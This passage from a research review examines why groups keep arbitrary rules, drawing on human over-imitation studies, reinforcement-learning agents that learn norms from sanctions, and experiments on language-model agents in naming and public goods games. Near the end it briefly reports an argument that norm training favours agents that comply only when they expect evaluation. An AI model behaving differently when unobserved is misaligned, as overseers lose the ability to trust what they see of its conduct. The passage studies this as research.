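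McElreath and colleagues reject the common idea that markers let people reserve their generosity for their own group, because a selfish person could display the marker, accept help and give none. In their model, a false marker brings no such gain, because it only leads to a partner who follows a different norm. The argument can extend to cooperation if punishment makes cheating unprofitable. Each person then does best to follow the local norm, and a marker can help people find others who share it. Punishment still sustains the cooperation, and Boyd and Richerson had earlier argued that punishment can stabilize a very wide range of behaviour.

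The model predicts that markers and norms change at the same borders and are most closely linked there. In a simulated ring of ten groups, the two were closely related where regions met and hardly related in the middle of a region. Ian Hodder's research around Lake Baringo in Kenya suggests a similar pattern, but McElreath and colleagues consider the data inadequate to test the prediction.

This explanation fits arbitrary customs better than arbitrary rules. In the basic model, nobody punishes a person for wearing the wrong hat; that person just ends up with less suitable partners. Köster and colleagues add that a society could save effort by keeping only a few markers, whereas real societies have many silly rules.

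### Customs whose purpose nobody knows

A custom can protect people who don't know what it is for. According to *Food taboos*, the consequences of avoiding a food may take months, years or even generations to appear. Adding ash to maize is one protective custom. Ash or lime makes the cooking water alkaline, and *Traditional Foods From Maize (Zea mays L.) in Europe* reports that alkaline treatment releases between 8 and 65 percent of the niacin in the grain. Europeans adopted maize without this custom, and leaving out the ash would have seemed harmless to a cook. Pellagra, a disease caused by niacin deficiency, had been unknown in Europe, but it spread from Spain to Italy, France and Romania among people who lived mostly on maize.

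A learner who cannot tell which steps matter may do best to copy them all. Silly rules would then do nothing for the group themselves, but would survive as a by-product of the copying that preserves useful customs. Köster and colleagues again object that a society would do better with fewer useless rules. The objection is less convincing here, because a group cannot drop its useless rules if it does not know which ones they are.

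Much of the evidence for such copying comes from experiments on over-imitation, the copying of actions that visibly do nothing to achieve the goal. *‘Over-imitation’* (Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 54 studies of it. In the first of these, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a treat out of a puzzle box, and included some unnecessary actions. Both species tended to copy everything when the box was opaque. When it was transparent, the chimpanzees left out the unnecessary actions, but the children still performed them.

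Hoehl and colleagues warn that laboratory experiments may inflate rates of over-imitation, because children may copy every step to show that they paid attention. However, *Social Learning in the Real-World* found over-imitation in both children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment.

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, tested three explanations. Children might wrongly believe that the adult's extra action is necessary, want to be like the adult, or see the action as part of how one is supposed to play the game. Copying is consistent with all three, so the experimenters also watched how children reacted when someone else left the action out. A child who saw it as part of the rules should object even after seeing the game work without it, while a child who merely believed it was necessary should not.

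The study tested 95 children aged about three and five. An adult showed them games such as ringing a bell, each with an extra action on a separate, physically unconnected object. She presented the whole sequence to some children as an activity with an invented name, "daxing", and to the others as a way to ring the bells. A puppet then played the game once with the extra action and once without it. Children in both groups often copied the extra action. They protested only when the puppet left it out, and did so more often if they had learned the game as "daxing".

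Keupp and colleagues credit Ben Kenward's 2012 study with the first evidence that children criticize others for leaving out actions that achieve nothing. These protests support the idea that children readily turn arbitrary behaviour into rules. They are also evidence that ignorance does not fully explain silly rules, because the children could see that the action was useless and still insisted on it.

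*Reading the Room* tested whether language models also copy too much. A newcomer model had to answer exam questions with help from two other models, which shared their answers only if it followed an unstated norm, such as including a certain symbol. The other models also had personal habits that did not affect whether they shared answers. The better a newcomer followed the norm, the more it tended to copy the habits.

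The experimenters then limited answers to 200 words and gave the other models long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering, so that copying a habit left less room for the answer. The newcomers' accuracy and compliance with the norm both fell steeply in nearly all versions. The experimenters conclude that the newcomers kept copying the habits, whereas children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a drawback. A tight word limit alone could also have lowered both scores, so this evidence is less direct than the finding that the newcomers copied the habits when copying had no such drawback.

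### What would separate the explanations

Suppose a fishing village already punishes people who steal nets and adds a rule that everyone must wear a hat outdoors. The four explanations differ on what the hat rule would do and where it would matter most.

| Explanation | Effect of the hat rule | Where it should matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Villagers get better at punishing | Where many people are inexperienced at it |
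| Legibility | Villagers learn how many others punish | Where people are unsure about enforcement |
| Group markers | People with the same norms find one another | Near villages with different norms |
| Causal opacity | None, but the rule survives alongside useful customs | Where people cannot test customs one by one |

The practice and legibility explanations are the hardest to tell apart, because both depend on frequent breaches or chances to punish them. Changing what people can see could separate them. If villagers fined bareheaded neighbours in private, they would still get practice, but the rest of the village would learn nothing about enforcement. If the village had an accurate public record of who was willing to punish, the hat rule would add no information but would be just as useful as practice.

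A village where most people have stopped punishing would be a sharper test. If legibility is the main effect, the hat rule should make people leave sooner, because it shows them earlier that nobody will protect their nets. If practice is the main effect and punishing is still worthwhile, the rule should instead help enforcement recover.

The marker explanation requires neighbouring villages to have different rules. If every other village adopted the same hat, it would no longer help anyone choose a partner, but it would still provide practice and information about enforcement. An isolated village would have no use for the hat as a marker.

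Researchers could test causal opacity by convincing the villagers that hats have no hidden benefit. If the villagers had kept the rule only because it might matter, they should then lose interest in enforcing it. Continued enforcement would be only weak evidence against causal opacity as the origin of the rule, because the children in Keupp and colleagues' experiment also enforced an action that visibly did nothing.

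In the berry experiment, arbitrary rules could have helped the group in few ways other than through practice, because agents could not leave their group, had no neighbours with other norms and did not inherit customs from earlier generations. In the preprint, Köster and colleagues nevertheless presented the experiment as bringing legibility into multi-agent reinforcement learning, because silly rules provide more data about punishing. The published version emphasizes practice instead. To compare the explanations directly, experimenters would have to let agents leave, have contact with other groups, or inherit customs from earlier agents.

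## How agents learn which acts their group punishes

In the berry experiment, the designers fixed the taboos in advance. In other simulations, the rule may develop from whatever agents happen to punish early in training, or newcomers may infer it from what others do. These simulations show how a group comes to have one rule rather than another, and whether a learner could tell which of its group's rules prevent harm and which are arbitrary.

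### Why punishment can uphold any rule

Groups that punish will not necessarily end up with useful rules. The classic argument comes from Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, and the words in brackets are the part that matters here. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, give a simple form of the underlying condition. Let *c* be what a person loses by obeying a rule, *y* the share of the group that punishes violations, and *p* the loss a violator would suffer if everyone punished. Obeying then pays when

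$$p\,y > c$$

This condition does not include the benefit to other people. Suppose a village expects every household to burn two sacks of grain a year, and a household that refuses would lose the equivalent of three sacks if everyone punished it. If 80 percent of the villagers punish, a household loses 2.4 sacks by refusing and 2 by burning. Each household does better to burn its grain, although the village as a whole would be richer without the rule.

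The villagers must also have a reason to keep punishing. Boyd and colleagues point out that punishers are at less of a disadvantage when violations are rare, because they rarely have to punish anyone. But some disadvantage remains, which leaves the second-order free-rider problem that Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe. One remedy is to punish people for failing to punish. A villager will then enforce the grain rule if the penalty for not enforcing it is larger than the burden of enforcing it, again whether or not the rule does any good.

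A useless or harmful rule can therefore persist once enough people enforce it. In the village, the threshold is two thirds of the villagers. If only half punished, a villager who refused would lose 1.5 sacks, and the burning would stop. The argument explains why a rule lasts but not how enough people come to enforce it.

Agents in this model don't need to know what a rule is for, and as in the orchard, the thief doesn't consider the victim's loss. For the person who obeys them, a rule against theft and a rule about burning grain differ only in the values of *p*, *y* and *c*.

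### A classifier trained on other agents' sanctions

Agents can get past the threshold by copying one another's punishments. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that do this. Each agent learns to predict what its group punishes and earns a small bonus for punishing in line with its predictions.

An agent has an opportunity to punish when another agent is within range of its beam and the beam is ready. If it fires, the event counts as disapproval; otherwise it counts as approval. Every agent can access a public record of these events, which includes what the potential punisher saw at the time. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the record to gossip, or to a database of the times drivers honked at one another.

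Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a neural network that takes an image of a scene and returns Ψ, the estimated probability that the group would punish the agent in view. Training reduces the following error:

$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(x,\,z)} \Big[ z \log \Psi(x) + (1-z)\log\big(1-\Psi(x)\big) \Big]$$

Here *M* is the number of events, *x* is the scene, and *z* is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it did not. When the agent fired, the event adds about 0.1 to the sum if the classifier had put the probability of firing at 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability was 0.1.

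Agents let most opportunities to punish pass, so each training batch contains 32 punished scenes and 1,024 unpunished ones. The two groups carry equal weight, so a well-trained classifier gives a score above 0.5 to any scene in which agents fire the beam more often than average. If agents fire at 3 percent of all opportunities but at 4 percent of those that involve a grey agent, grey agents score about 0.57 and count as disapproved, even though the others let 96 percent of these opportunities pass.

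The score changes the agent's own reward through a bonus or penalty:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if the agent fires and } \Psi \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if the agent fires and } \Psi < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it does not fire} \end{cases}$$

Vinitsky and colleagues used two games. In one, α was 0.2, β was 0.4, and an ordinary berry was worth 1. In the other, α was 1, β was 2, and an apple was worth 1. The policy also receives the classifier's output as an input, so an agent can take it into account before firing.

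Agents learn to obey to avoid being hit by the beam, and they get no bonus for obeying. The first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards deducts 10 points and removes the agent from the game for another 25 steps.

These parts reinforce one another. If agents happen to hit grey agents slightly more often than others, their classifiers begin to label grey as disapproved. The bonus then makes them hit grey agents more often, which makes the pattern in the record clearer. Through this process, which Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect, a group can move from nearly random punishment to consistent enforcement without anyone having chosen the rule.

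### Red, green or blue

The first game, Allelopathic Harvest, has 16 agents and 384 sites where red, green or blue berries grow. An agent can replant a site in another colour. The more sites a colour occupies, the faster each of its berries grows back, so a field of one colour regrows three times as fast as an evenly mixed one. Each berry earns an agent 1 point, except that half of the agents earn 2 for red and the other half earn 2 for green.

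If all agents eat equally often and take whatever they find, the field's colour affects their average earnings as follows.

| Field | Speed of regrowth | Average points per berry | Relative earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly mixed | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All blue | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| All red or all green | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Any shared colour is much better than none. Blue is the worst of the three, because no agent earns more from blue than from red or green and half of them earn less. Agents earn nothing for planting, so each would rather eat while others plant.

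In the second game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, agents must clean polluted water to make apples grow. The water has two kinds of pollution, and cleaning helps only if the agents concentrate on the same kind.

In both games, agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned, and can turn grey if they eat without working. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to a child with chocolate on its face after stealing a cookie. In the berry experiment, the mark itself identified an offender. In these games, the colour shows only what an agent has been doing, and the group's record of punishment determines whether that counts as an offence.

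In an earlier version of the berry game, the agents also learned to keep recolouring berries so that others would not mistake them for free riders. The designers then made agents turn grey less often when one colour dominated the field.

Vinitsky and colleagues compared their agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm, A3C, but had no classifier or bonus. They ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times. With the classifier, the most common berry colour covered more than half of the sites on average. Collective return also rose in both games, even after subtracting the losses from punishment and leaving out the bonus. The paper plots these gains as learning curves but doesn't give their size.

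The gains must have come from a change in whom agents hit rather than from less punishment, because the number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game. In the berry game, agents that planted the dominant colour could avoid some of the punishment that free riders and planters of other colours received.

Different groups settled on different colours, and some settled on blue. Vinitsky and colleagues attribute this to accidents early in training. If agents happen to plant blue and punish free riders, their classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved. Groups that reached a single colour mostly kept it, although one fell back into free riding. This is a small-scale version of Boyd and Richerson's "anything else", but even the blue groups should have been better off than a group with a mixed field.

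These norms persist partly because the designers stopped training the classifiers after 50 to 100 million steps. When they let training continue in the cleaning game, collective return rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once a rule succeeds and nobody commits the offence, the record no longer contains examples of it, so the classifier may stop predicting the group's disapproval. Another is that agents kept hitting cooperative agents by accident, and the classifiers learned to recommend hitting them. Making the record private had a milder effect. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves still did better than agents without classifiers.

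The classifier receives images and a record of who fired, but no information about anyone's losses, so it has no way to tell harmful acts from arbitrary offences. Vinitsky and colleagues write that acts in their simulation do not have "any objective normative status" and count as transgressions only because of what the group has punished. Some information about harm may reach the record indirectly, since agents also fire at rivals for berries, but the record does not distinguish those shots from random ones.

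The berry game would also be a poor place to look for the moral–conventional distinction, because which act does damage depends on which colour the group has adopted. Planting red slows everyone's harvest in a blue field but speeds it up in a red one.

### Inferring a rule from what others forgo

An observer can learn a rule without seeing any punishment. If a hungry person walks past ripe apples on a neighbour's land, there may be a rule against taking them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built agents that reason this way. Each agent assumes that everyone else knows and follows a shared set of rules while pursuing their own interests, and tries to work out the rules.

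The agents start with a list of 68 possible rules, such as "don't step onto a square with an apple on someone else's land" or "clean the river when it is more than 30 percent dirty". They give each rule a prior probability of 0.05. When an agent sees another agent take action *a*, it updates its belief in each rule *v* separately:

$$P(v \mid a) \propto \pi(a \mid v)\,P(v)$$

π(*a* | *v*) is the probability that an agent would take action *a* if *v* were the only rule. The observer calculates this by planning from that agent's point of view and assuming that the agent picks better actions more often, with probability proportional to $e^Q$, where *Q* is the action's value.

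In a simplified case, an agent can take an apple on a neighbour's land for 1 point or walk past it for 0 points. Without a rule, it walks past with probability 1/(1 + *e*), or 27 percent. If a rule forbids taking the apple and breaking the rule loses the agent 1 point, both options are worth 0 and the probability of walking past rises to 50 percent. An observer who sees the agent walk past therefore raises its belief in the rule from 5 to about 9 percent, while one who sees it take the apple lowers that belief to about 3.5 percent. After ten agents have walked past and none has taken an apple, the belief exceeds 95 percent.

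Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in a world with apple orchards, private land and a river that needs cleaning. Three experienced agents followed five rules while a newcomer watched for 300 steps. On average over 13 runs, the newcomer learned 83 percent of those rules. But only 32 percent of the rules it believed in were real, which suggests it ended up with about thirteen rules, about four of them correct.

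Some of the mistakes came from overlapping rules, such as several versions of the river rule with different thresholds. In another case, the newcomer concluded that a rule forbade moving about while the river was very dirty, because the experienced agents kept the river clean and so never did this. It also tended to conclude, wrongly, that farmers had no duty to pay the cleaner, because a farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed.

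Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents learned in 300 steps, whereas those in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments took tens of millions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents have much less to learn, because they begin with a list of possible rules and a working model of their world, and they can see everything that others do.

Shared belief sustains a rule because the agents dislike breaking rules they believe in. If an act breaks rule *v*, its reward falls by the agent's belief in the rule multiplied by a fixed cost *C*:

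$$R'(a) = R(a) - P(v)\,C(v)$$

For example, if the forbidden apple is worth 1 and *C* is 2, taking it stops being worthwhile once the agent's belief exceeds one half. The agent then leaves the apple alone, which gives everyone watching more evidence for the rule. In the experiments, agents used simpler methods. They either obeyed every rule they were at least 95 percent sure of or picked rules at random according to their beliefs and obeyed those for a few steps.

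Since no agent punishes another, these rules are closer to conventions than to norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that their experiments do not settle where the motivation to comply comes from, and that designers can often build that motivation into a machine.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested whether rules could outlast the agents that first followed them by replacing agents that reached a maximum age with newcomers that had no strong beliefs. A limit on taking apples survived even when each agent lived only 50 steps, but agents forgot duties such as cleaning the river even when they lived 600 steps. Duties applied only to agents with a particular role, so newcomers had few examples to watch. Agents also changed the rules they were following every ten steps and often abandoned a job halfway through, which left even less to observe.

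Three newcomers who started without any experienced agents still came to agree on rules. In 8 of 13 runs, they adopted a useful rule requiring one role to clean the river, and in 6 they adopted a rule against moving while facing east. (The paper prints these frequencies as 0.61 and 0.46 percent, but they match 8/13 and 6/13.) Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call many of the rules that emerged "silly" and attribute them to the agents' built-in dislike of breaking rules. When one agent tries out a rule by chance, the others treat its behavior as evidence for the rule, without considering whether the rule is worth having.

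These agents have more of the information needed to recognize harm than Vinitsky and colleagues' agents do. They model what other agents want, and could in principle use that model to infer that taking an apple leaves its owner with less while moving east does not. But the experiments don't use the model this way. Both rules start with the same probability, and the agents update their beliefs in both by the same formula. A designer could give rules that protect other agents a higher prior probability or a larger penalty for violation. The distinction would then come from the designer, and it would remain unclear whether agents could learn it themselves.

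### An institution that announces the rule

In human groups, chiefs, councils and courts announce some of the rules, as the lawspeaker did in medieval Iceland, so members don't have to infer them all. In *Altared Environments*, Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues gave a group of learning agents a simple institution of this kind, an "altar" in the middle of the map that displays the approved berry colour. An agent that steps onto the altar keeps the image in memory.

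The game is a version of Allelopathic Harvest with 16 agents. An agent loses 10 points whenever it is hit. In the altar condition, an agent gains 10 points for hitting another whose colour differs from the altar's and loses 10 for hitting one whose colour matches. Punishers therefore gain points on average if they are right more than half of the time. Trivedi and colleagues compared the altar condition with a "hidden rule" condition, which had the same rewards but no altar, and with a third condition, which had no rule and in which agents lost no points for punishing.

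Without a rule, the agents never settled on a colour. With a rule, over 95 percent of the berries were the approved colour halfway through an episode, whether or not there was an altar. The groups with an altar earned the most from eating berries, after subtracting the losses of punished agents. They also kept punishing free riders late in training, whereas agents under the hidden rule largely stopped.

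Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the altar helped agents connect the announced rule with the rewards for enforcing it. This is hard to establish from the experiment because the altar always displayed red, so an agent that had learned to punish everyone who wasn't red would behave just like one that consulted the altar. The hidden rule also always favoured red, so the altar gave agents no information about the rule that they couldn't get from their rewards. The paper does not report how often the experimenters repeated each condition, so chance may also have contributed to the difference. A stronger test would change the altar's colour between episodes, and Trivedi and colleagues propose such changes for future research.

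The altar does not help agents recognize harm either. It displays a colour, and the experimenters reward agents for enforcing it. If it displayed a ban on stealing, agents would learn that punishing thieves earns a reward, just as they now learn that punishing planters of green berries does.

The earlier *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019) connects institutions to rewards more directly, since agents receive their main reward only if their whole course of action follows every rule of an institution. *Normative Modules* (2024) instead lets an agent built on a language model decide which institution to follow. The agent gives more weight to the institution that better predicts what the community criticizes, and in larger groups it learned to disobey an institution that the others ignored. This is better evidence than the altar experiment that an agent can learn which authority matters.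 A language model may already have learned from its training text which acts hurt people, but the module weights institutions only by how well they predict criticism.

Some of the researchers behind the altar experiment have since turned this approach into a wider proposal. In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argued that AI systems should adapt to the changing norms of human societies instead of relying on a fixed document. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute calls the ability to do this "normative competence". Boyd and Richerson's argument raises a difficulty for this proposal, because groups can enforce harmful rules as firmly as useful ones. A system that adapts well to whatever its group punishes will adapt to the harmful rules too, unless it has some other way to judge them.

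Agents may also obey only where they expect punishment. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that teaching norms by scoring behaviour favours agents that comply when they expect evaluation. This is hard to detect in Vinitsky and colleagues' berry game, because an agent that eats berries unseen may still turn grey and be found out later. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents would have a reason to obey even when alone, since they incur the same penalty for breaking a rule whether or not anyone is watching. That penalty applies equally to taking a neighbour's apples and to walking east.

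## Conventions and sanctions among language-model agents

Unlike the agents that planted berries or followed altars, language models begin with a great deal of knowledge about human customs. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Experimenters turn it into an agent by describing a situation in words (the prompt) and treating the model's reply as its move. In the experiments below, the network does not change during play, so an agent adapts only because each new prompt includes a record of earlier rounds.

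Groups of language-model agents quickly settle on arbitrary conventions. The evidence that they use punishment to uphold rules is weaker, and it is hard to tell how much of their behaviour comes from their interactions and how much from their training text.

### The naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tests whether language models can form a convention without a leader. In each interaction, two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each pick one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50. As in the road example, any option works as long as everyone picks the same one, but here there are ten options instead of two. Two agents that choose at random match one time in ten and lose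 35 points each on average, while agents in a group with a shared letter always gain 100.

An agent's prompt lists its last five interactions and describes a game between two players. The prompt never mentions a group, so the agents have no instruction to seek a group-wide agreement. The experimenters also shuffled the list of letters every time so that its order could not favor any letter.

Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents had agreed on a letter by round 15. The length of a round scales with the size of the group. Groups of agents running Llama 2, the oldest of the four models, took longer. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents agreed at a similar speed, and Llama 3 groups that could choose from the whole alphabet also reached agreement.

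The shared letter is a convention, but nobody enforces it. The game's rules impose the 50-point loss, and an agent can't punish a partner for choosing the wrong letter. Every agent in a group may write M without any of them disapproving of Q. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that converging behaviour alone does not show that a group of language models has a norm. Experimenters would also have to measure what the agents expect others to do and what they believe others think they ought to do.

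### Biases that appear only in groups

Some letters won much more often than others. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the game with only Q and M. Agents with an empty memory chose the two about equally often, but most groups ended up with M. The researchers then took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added a committed minority of agents that always chose the other letter.

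| Model | Groups that settled on M | Minority needed to overturn M | Minority needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Single Llama 3 agents chose Q very slightly more often than M (2,565 times out of 5,000), yet all 40 groups settled on M. The evidence for Claude is weak, at least with this pair of letters, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8 percent of the time.

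The bias comes from how agents respond to a mixed history. After one match, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeated its letter, and after one mismatch it almost always switched. If agents did nothing else, mismatched pairs would swap letters and the number of agents using each letter would stay the same. But at the third choice, an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85 percent of the time, while one that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Across the likely histories, agents chose M 51 percent of the time on their first turn and 56 percent on their third. M then produced more matches, which made agents still more likely to choose it.

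The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varied widely. Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25 percent. Llama 3.1 groups that started with Q abandoned it without any committed agents, while Llama 2 groups gave up M only when two thirds of the agents were committed to Q. The comparison between models is rough, because the Llama 3 groups were larger, had a shorter memory and had only three runs per experiment instead of ten. But within each model except Claude, M was harder to dislodge than Q, although both letters earned the same points. How firmly a group holds an arbitrary rule can therefore depend on tendencies of the model that a test of single agents would miss.

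### Punishment in public goods games

An agent that picks the wrong letter loses as much as its partner does. But in a public goods game, an agent can gain at the others' expense, which gives them a reason to punish it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven language-model agents play such a game for 15 rounds. In each round, each agent joined one of two institutions, only one of which allowed sanctions. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its institution's pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the institution's members.

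Members of the sanctioning institution received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on one another. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and a token spent on punishment took away three. If all seven agents join this institution, each contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that gave it. An agent that contributes nothing therefore saves about 15 tokens. If each of the other six members spent one token to punish it, it would lose 18, more than it saved by free riding.

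| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning institution | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted their design from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, which is also the source of the human figures. People relied mostly on punishment, while every model relied mostly on rewards. The four conventional models contributed more than o1-mini and the other reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The models all date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

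Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that the models may not understand deterrence and may only be seeking positive interactions. But the results have simpler explanations. A punishment destroys four tokens in total, whereas a reward only moves one token from one agent to another. Groups of conventional models also had little to punish, because none of their agents were free riders, defined as agents that contributed five tokens or fewer. Free riding was common among o1-mini agents, but they mostly chose the institution in which nobody could punish them.

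The table also gives little evidence that sanctions caused the cooperation. GPT-4o agents contributed well over half of their tokens with hardly any punishment, and o3-mini agents always joined the sanctioning institution but contributed less. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a better test, which compares the same game with and without punishment. Adding a punishment stage did not increase cooperation at any model size. Agents did not retaliate either, since the punishment they received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment they gave in the next. One model, with 32 billion parameters, did aim its punishment at low contributors.

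*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Horiguchi and colleagues in which conversation between agents led to metanorms, such as punishing those who fail to punish rule-breakers. However, the models could have learned this idea from their training text.

### Arbitrary rules beside rules against harm

None of these experiments shows whether language-model agents enforce arbitrary rules as readily as rules against harm, because none gives the same agents both kinds of rule to enforce. The naming game has an arbitrary convention, but agents can't punish each other for breaking it. In the public goods games, free riding leaves others with less and agents can punish each other, but there is no arbitrary rule.

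*Reading the Room* combines arbitrary rules with sanctions. Established agents withhold their answers from a newcomer that breaks the rule. But the experimenters told these agents the rule and built the refusals into the procedure, so the experiment tests whether a newcomer can learn an enforced rule, not whether a group would enforce one. Newcomers that had only a record of past discussions mostly failed to learn the rule. They did better when a separate component inferred the rule from examples or edited their answers to match the others'.

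A small change to the public goods game would allow a direct comparison between how agents punish free-riding and how they punish breaking an arbitrary rule. Suppose the group also requires every contribution to be an even number of tokens. An agent that contributes 19 tokens breaks this rule but helps the group almost as much as it can, while an agent that contributes nothing obeys the rule but free-rides. If punishing either agent took the same number of tokens, the experimenters could compare how many tokens the group spent punishing each offence.

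### What the models have already read

If the agents punished the free rider and ignored the odd number, they might have learned the distinction between harm and convention in training rather than developed it within the group. Their training text includes many discussions of fairness, theft and table manners, and perhaps descriptions of the public goods game itself. Training could also explain a single model's answers to Turiel's questions, but this problem is easier to overlook in a group, where the interaction also seems to explain the result.

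Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that agents in the naming game may only be reproducing outcomes described in the research literature on such games. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any known theory. Most models identified a coordination game and gave repeating the same choice as the best move after a match. Many, though fewer, predicted that play would converge on one choice. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options after a match, which makes repetition trivial.

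In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that agreement within pairs does not guarantee agreement across a group. If every agent stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. When the researchers asked the models whether they faced one player or a whole population, the models always answered one player, so they were probably not following a remembered account of how populations converge. A model that recited the textbook answer would keep a letter that everybody already used, but groups of Llama 3.1 agents that all used Q abandoned it without outside pressure.

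The reply is convincing for the naming game, largely because the agents could not have learned to choose M from any published study. It is less convincing for experiments on sanctions, because the literature contains plenty of advice on how to play those games. The prompt in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment states that the agent is playing "a public goods game", and o1-mini justified its choices in textbook terms, calling free-riding the "optimal strategy". The experimenters found largely the same patterns when they gave two of the models a story-like prompt, but that prompt did not hide the structure of the game. Flint Ashery and colleagues suspect that the problem could rule out some games. In informal tests of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, most models said they based their choices on existing research.

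People bring knowledge to experiments too. Barrie and Törnberg mention evidence that economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games.

### Controls for inherited judgments

Experimenters can reduce the problem by replacing familiar words with meaningless ones. Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the naming game with random strings of six letters and digits, and kept only the sets in which single agents had almost no initial preference for any string. Groups still developed a bias. The bias also appeared in the choices of a version of Llama 3.1 that had not had fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Fine-tuning therefore can't be the only source of the bias, though the original training text still could be.

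Even meaningless words can affect how often a model follows a rule. In *Reading the Room*, one combination of model and editing component followed the rule "begin with *gramblix*" 62 percent of the time and the equivalent rule "begin with *zorbax*" less than 2 percent of the time. An experiment that used *zorbax* for the arbitrary rule and *gramblix* for the rule against harm could show a large difference that had nothing to do with harm. To avoid this, experimenters would need to use many invented words and swap them between the two rules.

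An experiment could also use invented harms. Agents could "plim" or "dask", and in half of the groups plimming would take five points from another agent while dasking would do nothing. In the other half, the effects would be reversed. The prompt would not explain either act, so agents could learn about the damage only from the record of scores. If groups punished whichever act did damage, the sound of the words could not explain the result. But the models may have learned from human text that making others lose points is wrong, and the record of scores would be enough to trigger that judgment. Barrie and Törnberg similarly argue that unusual symbols are unlikely to stop a model from recognizing the structure of a coordination game.

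As a further control, experimenters could test each agent alone before the group meets. If an agent already punishes damage more than harmless rule-breaking, the interaction did not produce the difference. An agent that punishes both equally when alone may still have a bias that appears only when it responds to a history. The Llama agents, for example, had no clear preference between Q and M on their first move but responded unevenly to later histories. Experimenters would therefore also have to show single agents a range of invented histories, including ones in which the group punishes the harmless act and tolerates the damaging one.

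None of these controls removes what a model has learned about harm in general. Barrie and Törnberg consider the problem intractable without strict control over the training data. For the moral–conventional distinction, researchers would have to remove discussions of ethics as well as the stories, news reports and arguments in which people blame one another for causing harm, which would leave little ordinary text. Agents trained without language avoid this problem, although their designers can still build a distinction into the rewards.

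## Turiel's criteria for telling moral rules from conventions

Young children have often heard adults forbid hitting, so a four-year-old who says that hitting is wrong may mean only that adults punish it. Elliot Turiel checked this by asking whether hitting would still be wrong if the adults allowed it. A similar doubt applies to a language model, which may condemn harm only because it has read so many people who do.

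### The dispute with Piaget and Kohlberg

According to Killen and Smetana (2015), in *Origins and Development of Morality*, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner held that people acquire moral values through reward and punishment, much as they learn to ride a bicycle. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg believed instead that children work out moral ideas by reasoning about their own experience, but both thought the youngest children had a limited understanding of morality. Piaget described early morality as "heteronomous", meaning that children think right and wrong depend on obeying adults' rules. He thought they outgrew this by the age of eight to ten, mainly by playing with other children, who have equal standing and so have to agree on what is fair. Kohlberg similarly thought that young children equate being wrong with being punished.

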